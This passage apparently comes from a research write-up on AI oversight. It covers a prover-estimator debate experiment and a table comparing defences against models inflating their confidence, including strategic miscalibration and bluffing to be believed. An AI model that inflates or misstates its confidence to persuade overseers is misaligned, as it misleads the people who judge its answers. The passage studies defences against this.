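The experiment also departed from the protocol by training the estimator on the Brier score, using the larger models' verdicts on the smaller claims. In the protocol, the estimator's incentive comes from its contest with the prover, and it needs an outside verdict only in the last round. The experiment therefore didn't test whether that contest can produce honest probabilities, and it didn't include arguments built to hide an error. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the protocol, but the results do show that good incentives in theory may not be enough to make models learn.

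The table summarises how each defence might deal with the two sources of inflated confidence. The entries on strategic miscalibration are mostly inferences, because the calibration experiments did not reward the models for being believed.

| Defence | Trained-in miscalibration | Strategic miscalibration | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule in training | Large improvement on familiar tasks, less on others | Works if the penalty for a bluff exceeds the gain | Needs known answers |
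| Payment that cancels the model's stake | Adds nothing | Works if the overseer knows the stake | Small errors in the stake allow large exaggerations |
| Listener-aware training | Fewer wrong answers accepted in a small test | Untested | Could teach persuasion without an answer key |
| Hiding confidence statements | Blocks explicit inflation | Blocks explicit inflation | Loses useful doubt, and plain claims still sound sure |
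| Computed confidence | Often better than untrained statements, but training can inflate it | Resists changes of wording, but not consistent wrong answers | Needs repeated samples or access to the model |
| Opponent with limits and a right of reply | Can expose the underlying error | Can make a bluff riskier | The opponent may bluff too |
| Prover-estimator debate | Penalises predictable errors in theory | Penalises predictable errors in theory | Rejects some correct arguments, and the first training attempt failed |
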